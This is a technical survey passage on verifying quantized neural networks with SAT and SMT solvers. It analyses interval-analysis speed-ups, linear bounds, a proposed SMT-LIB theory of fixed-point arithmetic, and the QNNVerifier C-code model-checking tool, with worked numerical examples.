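| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 network, listed as 784-64-10 | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| 784-100-10 | 83.7% | 22% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 784-64-32-10 | 42% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |

If the 2021 network had two hidden layers, it was far easier to verify than another network with the same layers. A single hidden layer would explain the difference more simply, although training can also make networks of the same size easier or harder to verify. Henzinger and colleagues published both their networks, so the number of layers can be checked in the files. Either way, the method's success on the 2021 network doesn't carry over to a slightly larger one.

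### Was it a thousand times faster?

The paper claims a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude in its abstract and of more than three in its introduction. It supports this with the following times per image, which leave out all timeouts:

| Time in seconds | Earlier encoding, Lingeling | Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | Simplified encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, median | 8,803 | 2,798 | 5 |
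| MNIST, mean | 8,789 | 3,931 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 6,927 | 3,105 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean | 6,927 | 3,474 | 49 |

The paper doesn't state the unit, but 318 solved images at 90 seconds each take just under 8 hours, which matches the reported total of 7.9 hours.

On MNIST, the median time fell by a factor of about 1,760 from the first column to the last. Changing the SAT solver accounts for a factor of about three. With CaDiCaL in both cases, the simplifications reduced the median time by a factor of 560 on MNIST and about 780 on Fashion-MNIST. The mean times fell by factors of only 44 and 71, because a few hard images take up most of the remaining time.

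The medians in these ratios cover different sets of images. The earlier encoding's median with CaDiCaL covers 115 images, 92 of them at ε = 1, while the new median covers 318, including many harder ones. Leaving out timeouts therefore makes the earlier encoding look better than it was. On images that both encodings can solve, the speed-up may well exceed a thousand. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test at ε = 1, all 99 images together took under 15 seconds, or about 0.15 seconds each, though on a different machine and perhaps without counting the time to build the formula. At larger ε there are hardly any earlier times to compare with, so the number of solved images is a more useful measure than a ratio.

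The medians also can't be compared with the 18 minutes that Giacobbe and colleagues reported at 6 bits. Their 6-bit classifier was 73% accurate and probably had many zero weights, whereas the 2021 MNIST network is 97% accurate at the same word length.

### Which simplification mattered

Henzinger and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with one part of the method switched off at a time:

| Version | Solved, out of 391 | Total time for solved images |
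|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| No reuse of products | 316 | 7.7 h |
| No reduced widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| No interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |
| No clamp simplification | 88 | 83.2 h |

Nearly all of the gain comes from simplifying the clamps. Clamp simplification and width reduction both depend on the intervals, so switching off interval analysis leaves only the reuse of products. This version solved 107 images, fewer than the 115 solved by the earlier encoding with the same SAT solver. Reusing products and reducing widths without simplifying the clamps solved only 88. On their own, these two techniques therefore seem to reduce the number of images solved.

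With the clamps simplified, the other two techniques add two or three solved images out of 391. That gain could be chance, as the paper reports no repeated runs. Reducing the widths raised the total time by 2.8 hours, but that version also solved three more images, which would account for the whole increase if each took about an hour. The paper doesn't include a run with only interval analysis and clamp simplification, which would show whether the other two techniques are worth keeping.

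Henzinger and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in how Boolector works. It first tries a fast local search for a counterexample and turns to bit-blasting only if that fails. Reusing products and reducing widths make the circuit smaller but create more dependencies between variables, which may hinder the local search. This can explain only part of the result, because for a robust image the local search only delays the bit-blasting. It would matter most if many of the images were attackable, but the paper doesn't report how many were.

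Another possible reason is that Boolector can find some of these savings without help. The extra bits of an oversized sum are only copies of its sign bit, and two equal products are easy to recognise in a formula. Finding out that a clamp can never reach its lower limit is much harder because it requires a bound on a sum of hundreds of products, which SAT solvers handle badly. This would also explain why narrowing the sums helped so little, even though Giacobbe and colleagues had found that each additional bit roughly doubled the runtime. They had lengthened the weights and neuron values themselves, which adds information to the formula, whereas interval analysis removes only redundant bits.

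### Tighter bounds for other exact solvers

Later tools use bounds in the same way but pass the simplified problem to an integer linear solver, which works with linear inequalities over whole numbers instead of bits. Zhang and colleagues give each neuron one 0-or-1 variable for every value its output can take, so a 6-bit neuron needs 64 of them. In their worked example, interval analysis bounds one neuron's output between 0 and 8, so 9 variables are enough. In tests on 100 MNIST images with ε from 1 to 30, the intervals removed many variables and made solving faster, though they reduced the problem's size less as ε grew.

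*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces plain intervals with linear bounds, which describe each neuron's value in terms of other values in the network. The earlier pair of neurons with biases 4 and 8 shows why linear bounds can be tighter. Let s be the first neuron's sum. Rounding s/4 down lowers it by at most 3/4, so the first output lies between (s − 3)/4 and s/4. The second neuron's sum is s + 4, so its output lies between (s + 1)/4 and (s + 4)/4. Subtracting the first output from the second cancels s and leaves a difference between 1/4 and 7/4. Since both outputs are whole numbers, the difference must be 1, whereas intervals allowed anything from −3 to 5.

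Huang and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks, to compute such bounds. Their networks use PyTorch's quantization scheme, which rounds to nearest, so they bound the rounding using the fact that a rounded value differs from the exact one by at most 0.5. They express the clamp with two ReLUs, since Marabou already has good bounds for ReLUs. With limits L and U, the first ReLU computes z = max(x, L), and the second gives the final result as U − max(U − z, 0), which equals min(z, U).

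They then gave the exact solver 100 MNIST images per network, with a limit of five minutes each. The table shows how many timed out without and with the bounds:

| Network | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 256 | 67 → 11 | 99 → 62 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 |
| Two hidden layers of 512 | 97 → 16 | 100 → 89 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Three hidden layers of 100 | 95 → 8 | 100 → 78 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
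| Convolutional, 4 channels | 94 → 0 | 84 → 5 | 70 → 11 | 46 → 11 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 93 → 2 | 90 → 9 | 90 → 38 | 93 → 55 |

On the fully connected networks, the bounds make most queries solvable at ε = 4 but are almost useless at ε = 12. On the convolutional networks, they still help at ε = 16, possibly because each neuron has fewer inputs. Each convolutional neuron here takes a patch of 4 by 4 pixels as input, so changing each pixel by ε can move the neuron's sum by ε times the total magnitude of only 16 weights, compared with 784 in the fully connected networks.

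Computing bounds also takes time, which is wasted when the bounds are too loose. On a smaller network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, adding the bounds raised timeouts at ε = 12 from 31 to 36. Huang and colleagues report no run with plain intervals, so it isn't clear from their results how much of the improvement comes from the linear bounds. Even so, the results show that linear bounds can be useful despite the clamp, which Henzinger and colleagues had doubted.

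Developers who control the training can also make the network easier to bound. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, propagate intervals through the quantized network during training and adjust the weights to improve the resulting bounds. They pair this with a complete verification procedure that runs entirely on a GPU, and report that the combination clearly outperforms earlier methods. This training can't help verify an existing network as it stands, because retraining would change its weights.

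## An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic

A bit-vector formula contains only strings of bits, not fractions, so whoever writes it has to track where the binary point lies and write out every shift and clamp. *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposes a language in which a formula can use fixed-point numbers directly and specify how each operation rounds and overflows.

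Baranowski and colleagues proposed the theory because every verifier of fixed-point programs had its own version of the arithmetic. One group had defined the operations with bit-vectors but had not formalized rounding or overflow. UppSAT, a solver that approximates floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, left out rounding modes and added infinities. ESBMC, a model checker for C programs, supported fixed-point numbers, but Baranowski and colleagues could not determine exactly which operations it covered. Two tools could give different results for the same program even if neither had a bug, and anyone who wanted to reuse one group's solver first had to work out its rules for the arithmetic.

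SMT-LIB, the project that maintains the common language of SMT solvers, added a theory of floating-point numbers in May 2014. Baranowski and colleagues credit that theory with a burst of new solving methods, because it let research groups share test problems and compare results. They hoped a theory of fixed-point arithmetic would have the same effect.

### What an SMT theory consists of

*Integer Reasoning Modulo Different Constants in SMT* (2025) defines a theory as a signature and a class of interpretations. The signature lists the sorts (types of value) and operations that a formula may use, and the interpretations fix what the operations mean. In the theory of integers, for example, + always means ordinary addition, so a solver can't satisfy x + 1 = x by giving + another meaning.

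A theory determines which formulas are satisfiable but doesn't include an algorithm for checking them. Such an algorithm is called a decision procedure, and the same theory can have several. If two procedures disagree about a formula, at least one of them has a bug, because the theory determines the correct answer.

The fixed-point theory borrows much of its design from the floating-point one. Brain, Tinelli and colleagues, in *An Automatable Formal Semantics for IEEE-754 Floating-Point Arithmetic*, define each floating-point operation as the exact result followed by rounding, and Baranowski and colleagues do the same for fixed point. The two theories differ mainly in what can happen after the exact result:

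| | Floating-point theory | Fixed-point theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts | One for each exponent length and significand length | One for each total length and number of fractional bits, signed or unsigned |
| Rounding modes | Five, including two that round to nearest | Two, up and down |
| Result out of range | An infinity or the largest finite number | Saturation or wrap-around |
| Special values | Two infinities, "not a number", negative zero | None |
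| Addition | May round | Exact unless it overflows |
| Multiply and add with a single rounding | Yes | No |

The fixed-point theory is much simpler than the floating-point one because it has no special values. A floating-point comparison has to treat +0 and −0 as equal although their bits differ, and "not a number" as unequal to itself. Each fixed-point number has exactly one bit pattern in its format, so ordinary equality works.

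### Sorts, operations and modes

The sort (_ SFXP tb fb) contains the signed fixed-point numbers with tb bits in total, of which fb are fractional. Here tb is the word length B of earlier sections, and fb is F. The unsigned version is (_ UFXP tb fb). For example, (_ SFXP 8 4) contains the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. A constant specifies its bits and the number of fractional bits, so ((_ sfxp 4) #x34) is 52/16 = 3.25.

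A format's total length must be at least its number of fractional bits. This excludes an 8-bit format with 10 fractional bits, which could suit a layer whose weights are all very small. A user would have to store those weights in a longer format.

Each operation takes the modes it needs as arguments:

| Operation on signed numbers | Modes it takes |
|---|---|
| sfxp.add, sfxp.sub | Overflow |
| sfxp.mul, sfxp.div | Overflow and rounding |
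| Comparisons such as sfxp.lt | None |
| (_ to_sfxp tb fb), which converts a number to another format | Overflow and rounding |
| sfxp.to_real, which converts to a real number | None |

The names of the unsigned operations start with "ufxp". The rounding modes are roundUp and roundDown, and the overflow modes are saturation and wrapAround. The modes are set separately for each operation, so one formula can describe a device whose accumulator wraps around and whose outputs saturate.

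Both operands of an arithmetic operation must have the same format, and the result has that format too. This rule keeps the definitions short, but it matters a great deal for neural networks, as the neuron code below shows.

### Exact result, rounding, overflow

The theory treats every fixed-point number as a rational number n/2^fb, where n is an integer. Two functions then turn an exact result into a number of the required format. The function rnd rounds to a multiple of 1/2^fb, either down to the largest one that is not above the exact value or up to the smallest one that is not below it. The function ovf deals with the range. Under saturation it returns the nearest end of the range, and under wrap-around it adds or subtracts multiples of 2^(tb−fb) until the number fits. Multiplication and addition then become

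sfxp.mul(om, rm, x, y) = ovf(om, rnd(rm, x · y))

sfxp.add(om, x, y) = ovf(om, x + y)

where om is the overflow mode, rm is the rounding mode, and the operations on the right are exact. Addition needs no rounding, because the sum of two multiples of 1/2^fb is another one.

In (_ SFXP 8 4), the result of multiplying 1.3125 by −0.4375 depends on the direction of rounding. The numbers are 21/16 and −7/16, so the exact product is −147/256, or −9.1875/16. Rounding down gives −10/16 = −0.625, and rounding up gives −9/16 = −0.5625.

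The sum 6.5 + 3.25 = 9.75 overflows because it is above the maximum of 7.9375. Saturation gives 7.9375. Wrap-around subtracts 16, the width of the range, and gives −6.25.

The order of the two functions matters, as Baranowski and colleagues illustrate with unsigned 3-bit numbers that have two fractional bits. The largest such number is 1.75, and wrap-around subtracts multiples of 2. Suppose the exact result of an operation is 1.875 and the rounding mode is roundUp. Rounding first gives 2, which wraps to 0. Handling overflow first would leave 1.875 unchanged because it is below 2, and rounding would then give 2, which the format can't represent.

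Division by zero may return any number, as in SMT-LIB's theory of real numbers, but equal numerators must give equal results under the same modes. The solver therefore can't assign 1/0 different values in different places under the same modes.

None of the listed operations tests for overflow, but a formula can detect it in a sum by computing the sum with both saturation and wrapping. The two results are equal exactly when the sum fits. This test doesn't work for products, because a product that overflows can give the same result in both modes. In (_ SFXP 8 4), for example, 5.25 × 4.5625 is exactly 383.25 sixteenths, which rounds down to 383. That saturates to 127 sixteenths, and it also wraps to 383 − 256 = 127.

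### The translation to bit-vectors

Baranowski and colleagues give two decision procedures, both of which translate the formula into a theory that solvers already support. The first uses bit-vectors and resembles the software that runs fixed-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. It stores only the numerator n, as a bit-vector of length tb, without storing the binary point. Comparisons become the corresponding bit-vector comparisons, and addition becomes bit-vector addition with the overflow handling the mode requires.

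A multiplication takes three steps. In (_ SFXP 8 4), take 3.3125 × 2.5, whose numerators are 53 and 40:

1. Widen both numerators to 16 bits and multiply them. The result, 2120, has eight fractional bits.
2. Round to four fractional bits. For roundDown, an arithmetic shift right by four places gives 132. For roundUp, one adds 15 before the shift and gets 133.
3. Handle overflow, since the largest numerator is 127. For saturation, compare the rounded value with 127 and −128 and replace it if it lies outside. For wrap-around, keep the low eight bits.

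| | Saturation | Wrap-around |
|---|---|---|
| roundDown | 7.9375 | −7.75 |
| roundUp | 7.9375 | −7.6875 |

Wrap-around adds almost nothing to the encoding here, because dropping the high bits requires no circuit. For division by zero, the translation introduces an unspecified function of the numerator and the modes, to which the solver may assign any values.

After the translation, an ordinary bit-vector solver checks the formula, usually by bit-blasting. Solvers often handle floating-point formulas the same way, because circuits can implement the floating-point operations and most solvers built for verification already support bit-vectors (Brain, 2019).

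### The translation to real arithmetic

The second procedure follows the definitions almost literally, turning every fixed-point variable into a real variable and every comparison into a comparison of real numbers. It must also restrict each input variable to values its format can represent, because otherwise the solver could choose a value such as 0.1, which has no finite binary expansion.

For the same product, the solver now computes 3.3125 × 2.5 = 8.28125 exactly. To round down to sixteenths, it multiplies by 16 to get 132.5, rounds that down to 132, and divides by 16 to get 8.25. The middle step uses the SMT-LIB function to_int, which returns the largest integer not above a real number. To round up, it negates the number, rounds down, and negates the result. To saturate, the translation compares 8.25 with the limits of the format. To wrap around, it computes (132 + 128) mod 256 − 128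 = −124, which represents −7.75.

Both to_int and the remainder add an unknown integer to the formula. Rounding v down to sixteenths means finding the integer n with n ≤ 16v < n + 1, and the solver may have to try many values of n. Addition with saturation needs only two comparisons and no unknown integer. Addition with wrap-around needs an unknown integer for every sum, so in this translation it is harder for the solver than saturation, even though it is simpler in hardware.

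The translation to real arithmetic may suit neural networks better than general programs, because a neuron's weighted sum is linear when its weights are constants, whereas a product of two variables is nonlinear and much harder to solve.

### How the two translations compared

There were no fixed-point benchmarks, so Baranowski and colleagues converted floating-point ones from the annual solver competition. They excluded a folder of simple regression tests and any problem that used operations missing from their theory, which left 218 problems. They replaced each floating-point sort with a fixed-point sort of the same total length, with half of its bits fractional. A 32-bit float, for example, became a 32-bit fixed-point number with 16 fractional bits, a format common in software libraries. They made four versions of each problem, one for every combination of rounding mode and overflow mode,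 for a total of 872 benchmarks.

They ran Boolector, CVC4, MathSAT, Yices2 and Z3 on the bit-vector translation, and the same solvers except Boolector on the real-arithmetic translation. Each run had a limit of 20 minutes and 8 GB of memory, and none reached the memory limit.

No two runs gave contradictory answers on any problem, which is good evidence that both translations follow the same definitions. Baranowski and colleagues also tested the translations against each other on random formulas.

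The bit-vector translation usually had fewer timeouts and crashes, and its results varied little with the modes. The real-arithmetic translation generally timed out more often under wrap-around than under saturation, which Baranowski and colleagues attribute to the integer conversions described above.

The problems that only one combination of solver and translation solved follow a similar pattern. Under wrap-around, all of them were solved with the bit-vector translation except one, which Yices2 solved with the real translation. Under saturation, only Yices2 had such problems in both translations. Running all the solvers in parallel solved more problems than any single solver, so the real translation is worth trying when the arithmetic saturates.

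The test problems aren't much like real fixed-point programs. Their constants come from floating-point code, where very large and very small numbers are common. The 32-bit format covers only about −32,768 to 32,768 in steps of 0.000015, so a constant of a million would saturate or wrap, and a constant of a billionth would become zero or a whole step. The converted problem may then have little to do with the original. This doesn't matter for comparing solvers, but it makes the results a weak guide to other formulas, such as those from networks, which have short words, constant weights and long sums. Baranowski and colleagues used only the bit-vector translation on their networks, so it is still unknown which of the two translations works better there.

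### Writing a neuron in the theory

The obvious way to write a sum of two products w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ in 8-bit numbers with four fractional bits is

```
(sfxp.add saturation
  (sfxp.mul saturation roundDown w1 x1)
  (sfxp.mul saturation roundDown w2 x2))
```

Each product has to return to the 8-bit format before the addition, so this formula rounds after every product. A deployed network keeps the exact products in a wide accumulator and rounds once, which can give a different result. For example, with weights of 3/16 and 5/16 and inputs of 9/16 and 11/16, the products are 27/256 and 55/256, or 1.6875 and 3.4375 sixteenths. Rounding each one down gives 1 + 3 = 4 sixteenths, whereas the exact sum of 5.125 sixteenths rounds down to 5.

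The error grows with the number of inputs. Rounding down loses a little under half a step per product on average, so the sum for a neuron with 16 inputs would be about 7.5 steps too low, which is almost 0.5 in this format.

Saturating every product can cause a larger error than wrap-around. With weights 3 and 1 and inputs 3 and −5, the exact sum is 9 − 5 = 4. The formula above caps the first product at 7.9375 and returns 2.9375. Wrap-around returns the exact sum because 9 wraps to −7, and −7 − 5 = −12 wraps to 4.

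To round once, one converts the weights and inputs to a wider format with eight fractional bits, which can hold every product exactly. Seventeen bits are enough for two products:

```
(define-fun wide ((v (_ SFXP 8 4))) (_ SFXP 17 8)
  ((_ to_sfxp 17 8) saturation roundDown (sfxp.to_real v)))

((_ to_sfxp 8 4) saturation roundDown
  (sfxp.to_real
    (sfxp.add saturation
      (sfxp.mul saturation roundDown (wide w1) (wide x1))
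      (sfxp.mul saturation roundDown (wide w2) (wide x2)))))
```

The modes inside the sum now have no effect, because nothing there rounds or overflows. Rounding and saturation happen only in the final conversion. With the four numbers above, the sum is exactly 82/256, which the conversion rounds to 5/16.

Writing the formula this way also allows rounding to nearest, which most deployed libraries use but the theory has no mode for. Adding 1/32, half of a final step, to the wide sum before the conversion rounds the result to nearest, with ties rounded up. The formula can also handle general multipliers. The multiplier of 0.005 from the earlier LiteRT example is an integer divided by 2^38, so it is a fixed-point number with 38 fractional bits.

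But the rule that operands and result share a format makes such formulas wasteful. Multiplying a 32-bit accumulator by that constant requires first converting the accumulator to a 70-bit format with 38 fractional bits. The translation to bit-vectors then doubles the width to 140 bits for the product, although a direct encoding needs only 64. Many of the extra bits are zeros or copies of the sign, and a solver may be able to simplify them. An operation that multiplied, summed and rounded once would avoid the problem. The floating-point theory has such an operation for a single product, and Brain and colleagues point out that it differs from a multiplication followed by an addition because it rounds only once.

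### The quantized-network case study

Baranowski and colleagues tried the theory on two small networks. Both used signed 8-bit numbers with four fractional bits and a ReLU capped at 7, just below the format's maximum. Training accounted for quantization, so rounding reduced accuracy only slightly. They translated the queries into bit-vector formulas and passed them to Boolector.

For the sums and activation functions, they used the encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues, which rounds only the final sum. They don't mention converting to a wider format, and without that conversion the theory's own multiplication would round every product. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code to see whether they did this.

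The first network controls a cart that balances a pole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. Its four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. It has a hidden layer of eight neurons and one output, which determines whether to push the cart left or right. The network reached the maximum average score of 500 points.

To find out which inputs the network relied on, Baranowski and colleagues limited the two speeds to small ranges and divided the possible positions and angles into 64 tiles. For each tile, they used the solver to check whether any input led to "left" and whether any led to "right". If only one check returns "sat", the network always makes the same decision in that tile.

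The resulting map showed that the network decides mainly by the angle and much less by the cart's position. It always moves the cart left above one angle threshold and right below another. Baranowski and colleagues found the lopsided pattern interesting because the task is symmetric.

The query may have caused some of the asymmetry. The paper gives the angular speed range as −0.02 to 0.2. In steps of one sixteenth, that range contains at most one negative speed but at least three positive ones, so the map would mostly cover poles turning one way. If −0.02 is a misprint for −0.2, the range is symmetric and the asymmetry comes from the network.

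A computer could answer this question without a solver by trying every input. If the network reads its inputs in the same 8-bit format, the position and the angle have 256 possible values each, and the two speeds have only about 10 and 5 values within their ranges, which makes a few million inputs in total. The example shows that the theory can express such a query, but it doesn't test how well the method scales.

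The second network has a hidden layer of 16 neurons and predicts a student's mathematics score from six inputs, including gender. The property is the fairness condition of Giacobbe and colleagues, which limits the gap between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender. Baranowski and colleagues used binary search to narrow down the largest gap.

The solver found a hypothetical student whose predicted score would drop by 11.5 points if the student were female instead of male, and proved that no student's score would drop by 11.75 points. The search was probably fine enough to find the exact maximum. An 8-bit output has at most 256 values, and if these cover the scores from 0 to 100 evenly, neighbouring scores are at least 0.39 points apart, so only one possible drop lies between the two bounds.

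Giacobbe and colleagues had found a 16-point gap at the same word length. They used a different, much larger network, so the smaller gap here isn't evidence that one way of quantizing is fairer than another.

### What became of the proposal

SMT-LIB has not adopted the theory. In January 2026, its *Theories* page listed nine theories, including bit-vectors, floating-point numbers and strings, but none for fixed point. *Announcing Version 2.7 of SMT-LIB* (Tinelli, 2025) describes the main additions in that version as a form of polymorphism, which lets one definition serve several sorts, and a theory of maps. The next major version seems unlikely to add a fixed-point theory, since a reply in *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3* says its theories will closely follow those of 2.7, with some more operators.

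Solvers have not adopted the theory either, as far as their documentation shows. Alt-Ergo's *SMT-LIB language* manual, for example, describes functions for rounding real numbers to floating-point formats but no fixed-point sorts. Anyone who wants to use the theory therefore has to translate it first. Baranowski and colleagues published their translations as an extension of pySMT, a Python library that works with many solvers, and planned to connect the theory to SMACK, a program verifier.

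Some other verifiers express fixed-point numbers as integers. SMT-LIB (2020) classifies a fixed-point problem generated with SPARK, AdaCore's verification system for Ada programs, under integer and real arithmetic. It classifies another from the Move Prover, a verifier for smart contracts, under integer arithmetic. Both problems date from 2020, when the theory appeared, so they don't show whether the developers later changed their methods.

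One library, the proof assistant Knuckledragger, does cite the proposal. It is written in Python and has a small fixed-point module in its package kdrag. For a given word length and exponent, the module defines a sort stored as a bit-vector, and a conversion that reads the bits as a signed integer and multiplies it by two raised to the exponent. An exponent of −4 gives four fractional bits. The module covers only the representation of the numbers and does not define addition, multiplication, rounding or overflow modes.

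Researchers may have done without the theory because fixed-point arithmetic is easy to encode directly. A floating-point operation needs a complicated circuit with many special cases, so sharing one correct implementation saves a lot of work. Baranowski and colleagues describe the procedures for floating point as much more complicated than theirs. A fixed-point multiplication takes a few lines of bit-vector code, and writing those lines directly also gives control over the width of each sum. Mathias Lechner, one of the theory's five authors, co-wrote the 2021 paper on interval analysis with Henzinger and Žikelić, which encodes its networks directly in bit-vectors.

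## QNNVerifier: checking the network's C code

Sena and colleagues start from a C program that computes the network's output, rather than from a mathematical description of the network as in the previous sections. ESBMC, an existing model checker for C, produces the formula from this program. A model checker searches every possible run of a program for one that violates a stated condition. *QNNVerifier* (2021) presents the method as an open-source tool.

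Because QNNVerifier checks C code, programmers can state properties in a language they know, and improvements to ESBMC and its solvers also improve the method. But the verified program usually isn't the one that runs on the device. Sena and colleagues treat C as a stand-in for many possible implementations. They generate single-threaded code from the trained weights and insert their own functions for the arithmetic, so a proof applies to a device only if the device computes the same way as those functions.

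### The annotated program

The workflow has five steps:

1. Generate C code from the trained network. *QNNVerifier* accepts any layer that keras2c, a converter for networks built with the Keras library, can handle.
2. Replace addition and multiplication with fixed-point functions, and replace activation functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables.
3. Replace the concrete input with unknown values and state the property with "assume" and "assert" instructions.
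4. Run Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, to compute an interval for each variable, and add the intervals as further assumptions.
5. Run ESBMC, which simplifies the program, translates it into an SMT formula and calls a solver.

The small neuron from the earlier sections looks like this after the annotations, with plain integers instead of the fixed-point functions:

```
int main() {
  int x1 = nondet_int();
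  int x2 = nondet_int();
  __ESBMC_assume(6 <= x1 && x1 <= 8);
  __ESBMC_assume(1 <= x2 && x2 <= 3);

  int s = 3*x1 - 5*x2 + 4;
  __ESBMC_assume(7 <= s && s <= 23);   /* from interval analysis */

  int t = s >> 2;
  int y = t < 0 ? 0 : (t > 15 ? 15 : t);
  assert(y <= 5);
  return 0;
}
```

The function nondet_int returns an arbitrary integer. ESBMC ignores every run that violates an assumption and looks for a run that violates the assertion. The first two assumptions describe the permitted inputs, and the assertion is the claim about the output. The claim is true for this program, but if the program is changed to round to nearest by computing (s + 2) >> 2, ESBMC should report the counterexample (8, 1).

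For a classifier, the assertion is that the expected class scores higher than every other class. Sena and colleagues leave out the final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, because it never changes their order.

The interval assumption only reduces the solver's work, since every permitted input satisfies it. But ESBMC doesn't check assumptions, so a wrong interval could hide a counterexample. In the version that rounds to nearest, an interval of 7 to 22 would exclude the only counterexample, the run with s = 23, and ESBMC would report that the claim holds. A proof therefore depends on Frama-C as well as on ESBMC and the solver. A user could check the intervals by turning them into assertions in a separate run.

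### From program to formula

ESBMC first gives each assignment its own variable, so no variable changes value. It then turns each assignment into an equation and each assumption into a condition, and adds the negated assertion to the formula. For the program above, this gives essentially the bit-vector query from the earlier section, with 32-bit words because an int is usually 32 bits wide.

Bounded model checking copies the body of a loop a fixed number of times, k, and checks the resulting program, so it misses any violation that needs more than k rounds. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, describe how ESBMC deals with this by raising k step by step. For each k, it looks for a violation within k rounds and then checks whether any run could need more rounds. If it finds no violation and no run could need more,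 the proof is complete because the search has covered the whole program.

ESBMC can always unroll a feed-forward network's loops completely because their lengths are fixed. A neuron with 25 inputs, for example, runs its loop exactly 25 times. *QNNVerifier* also offers k-induction, which shows that if a property holds in k consecutive iterations, it holds in the next one too. This can prove properties of loops of unknown length, such as the main loop of a controller that runs until someone switches it off, but a single pass through a feed-forward network doesn't need it.

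ESBMC then shortens the formula. Slicing removes every computation that the assertion doesn't depend on. If a network has three output neurons and the assertion involves only one, slicing removes the other two and any earlier neurons that feed only them. Constant propagation substitutes known values for variables, and expression simplification applies rules such as replacing "if c then a else a" with a.

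ESBMC can also call the solver while building the formula, to check whether a branch is possible. Sena and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes 2x − 3y can be negative, so ESBMC keeps its ReLU. A neuron that computes x + 4y can't be negative, so ESBMC removes the ReLU. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić remove unnecessary clamps in the same way, but they use intervals, which take less computation than ESBMC's solver call for each branch.

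### The fixed-point functions

A fixed-point format ⟨k, l⟩ in this method has k bits for the sign and whole part and l fractional bits. The whole network must use the same format, so layers can't have scales of their own as they do in Google's LiteRT. In the C code for a neuron, the line that adds one product to the running total becomes

```
result = fxp_add(result, fxp_mult(w_fxp, x_fxp));
```

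Sena and colleagues took these functions from DSVerifier, a tool for checking digital controllers, programs that repeatedly compute a control signal from measurements. DSVerifier writes a controller as C code in a fixed-point format chosen by the user and passes the code to a model checker. In *Bounded Model Checking of State-Space Digital Systems*, Monteiro (2016) used DSVerifier to run 300 checks on 25 controllers in about seven hours. All 25 were stable before quantization, but some failed the stability check afterward, and shorter word lengths caused more failures.

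The 2021 paper doesn't print the code of fxp_mult, but the function appears to round every product separately. Its result has the same type as its operands, and Sena and colleagues write that the functions return results in the chosen precision. Abreu, Cordeiro and Filho (2013), an overlapping group of authors, state explicitly in *Verifying Fixed-Point Digital Filters using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* that they quantize the inputs, the coefficients and the result of every arithmetic operation.

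Abreu and colleagues round to nearest, which can keep repeated multiplication from reaching zero. In one of their examples, a filter with four fractional bits halves its previous output at each step. Starting from 0.125, it reaches 0.0625, the smallest positive number in the format. Half of that is 0.03125, which is halfway between 0 and 0.0625 and rounds up, so the output stays at 0.0625. A similar filter that multiplies by −0.5 keeps alternating between 0.0625 and −0.0625, which is only possible if ties round away from zero.

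The neural-network tool may no longer use this rule. Sena and colleagues motivate their method with the network that has a threshold of 2.7, which violates its property only if the input conversion truncates. The conversion and the multiplication may follow different rules, or the group may have worked out the example separately. The functions' source code would settle both questions.

Deployed libraries instead requantize only the finished sum, which can give a very different result, as the earlier examples showed. Rounding each product to nearest doesn't remove the difference. For example, if sixteen products each equal 0.375/16, they all round to zero with four fractional bits, but their exact sum is 6/16.

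QNNVerifier's verdicts therefore don't carry over to LiteRT or CMSIS-NN, even for a network with suitable scales. The limitation lies in the functions and not in the approach, because ESBMC can check other C code just as well. For four fractional bits, with integer arrays w and x, a user could write

```
int acc = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i)
  acc += w[i] * x[i];
int t = (acc + 8) >> 4;
```

This keeps the products exact, adds them in a 32-bit register, and rounds the sum once to nearest. The same approach could in principle cover a library's own integer code, including its multipliers and double rounding.

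Abreu and colleagues' functions either report overflow as a violation or wrap the result around, depending on a flag. In one example, a filter adds half its previous output to an input between −1 and 1. Its output can approach 2, but the largest value the format can represent is 1.9375. ESBMC found that six inputs of 1 in a row cause an overflow.

Sena and colleagues instead choose formats in which a network's sums can't overflow. They scale all inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and bound each neuron by the total magnitude of its weights. The largest bound for their flower classifier is 23.3, and six bits including the sign are enough because they reach 31. The same bound covers every partial sum, so the additions can't overflow in any order.

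### Lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Neither translates simply into bit-vectors, so Sena and colleagues compute each function in advance at evenly spaced points and store the results in a table.

They also prove how many points are enough. Suppose the table covers an interval of length L and the function's slope is never steeper than λ. With N points, neighbouring points are L/(N − 1) apart. An input lies at most that far from the point whose value replaces it, so the error is at most λL/(N − 1). To keep the error below ε, it is enough that

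N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

The sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25, at 0. On the interval from −20 to 20, keeping the error to at most 0.01 takes 1 + 40 · 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 points. Outside that interval the function is so flat that one value on each side is enough. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, so even the shorter interval from −10 to 10 needs 2,001 points. If the program always picks the nearest point, the rule gives about twice as many points as necessary, because the input is then at most half a step away.

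The verdict from using the table is exact in two cases. In the first, the device uses the same table, so it is part of the program under test. In the second, the table stores the device's output for every number in the format. That takes 256 entries for an 8-bit format and 65,536 for a 16-bit format, but more than four billion for a 32-bit format.

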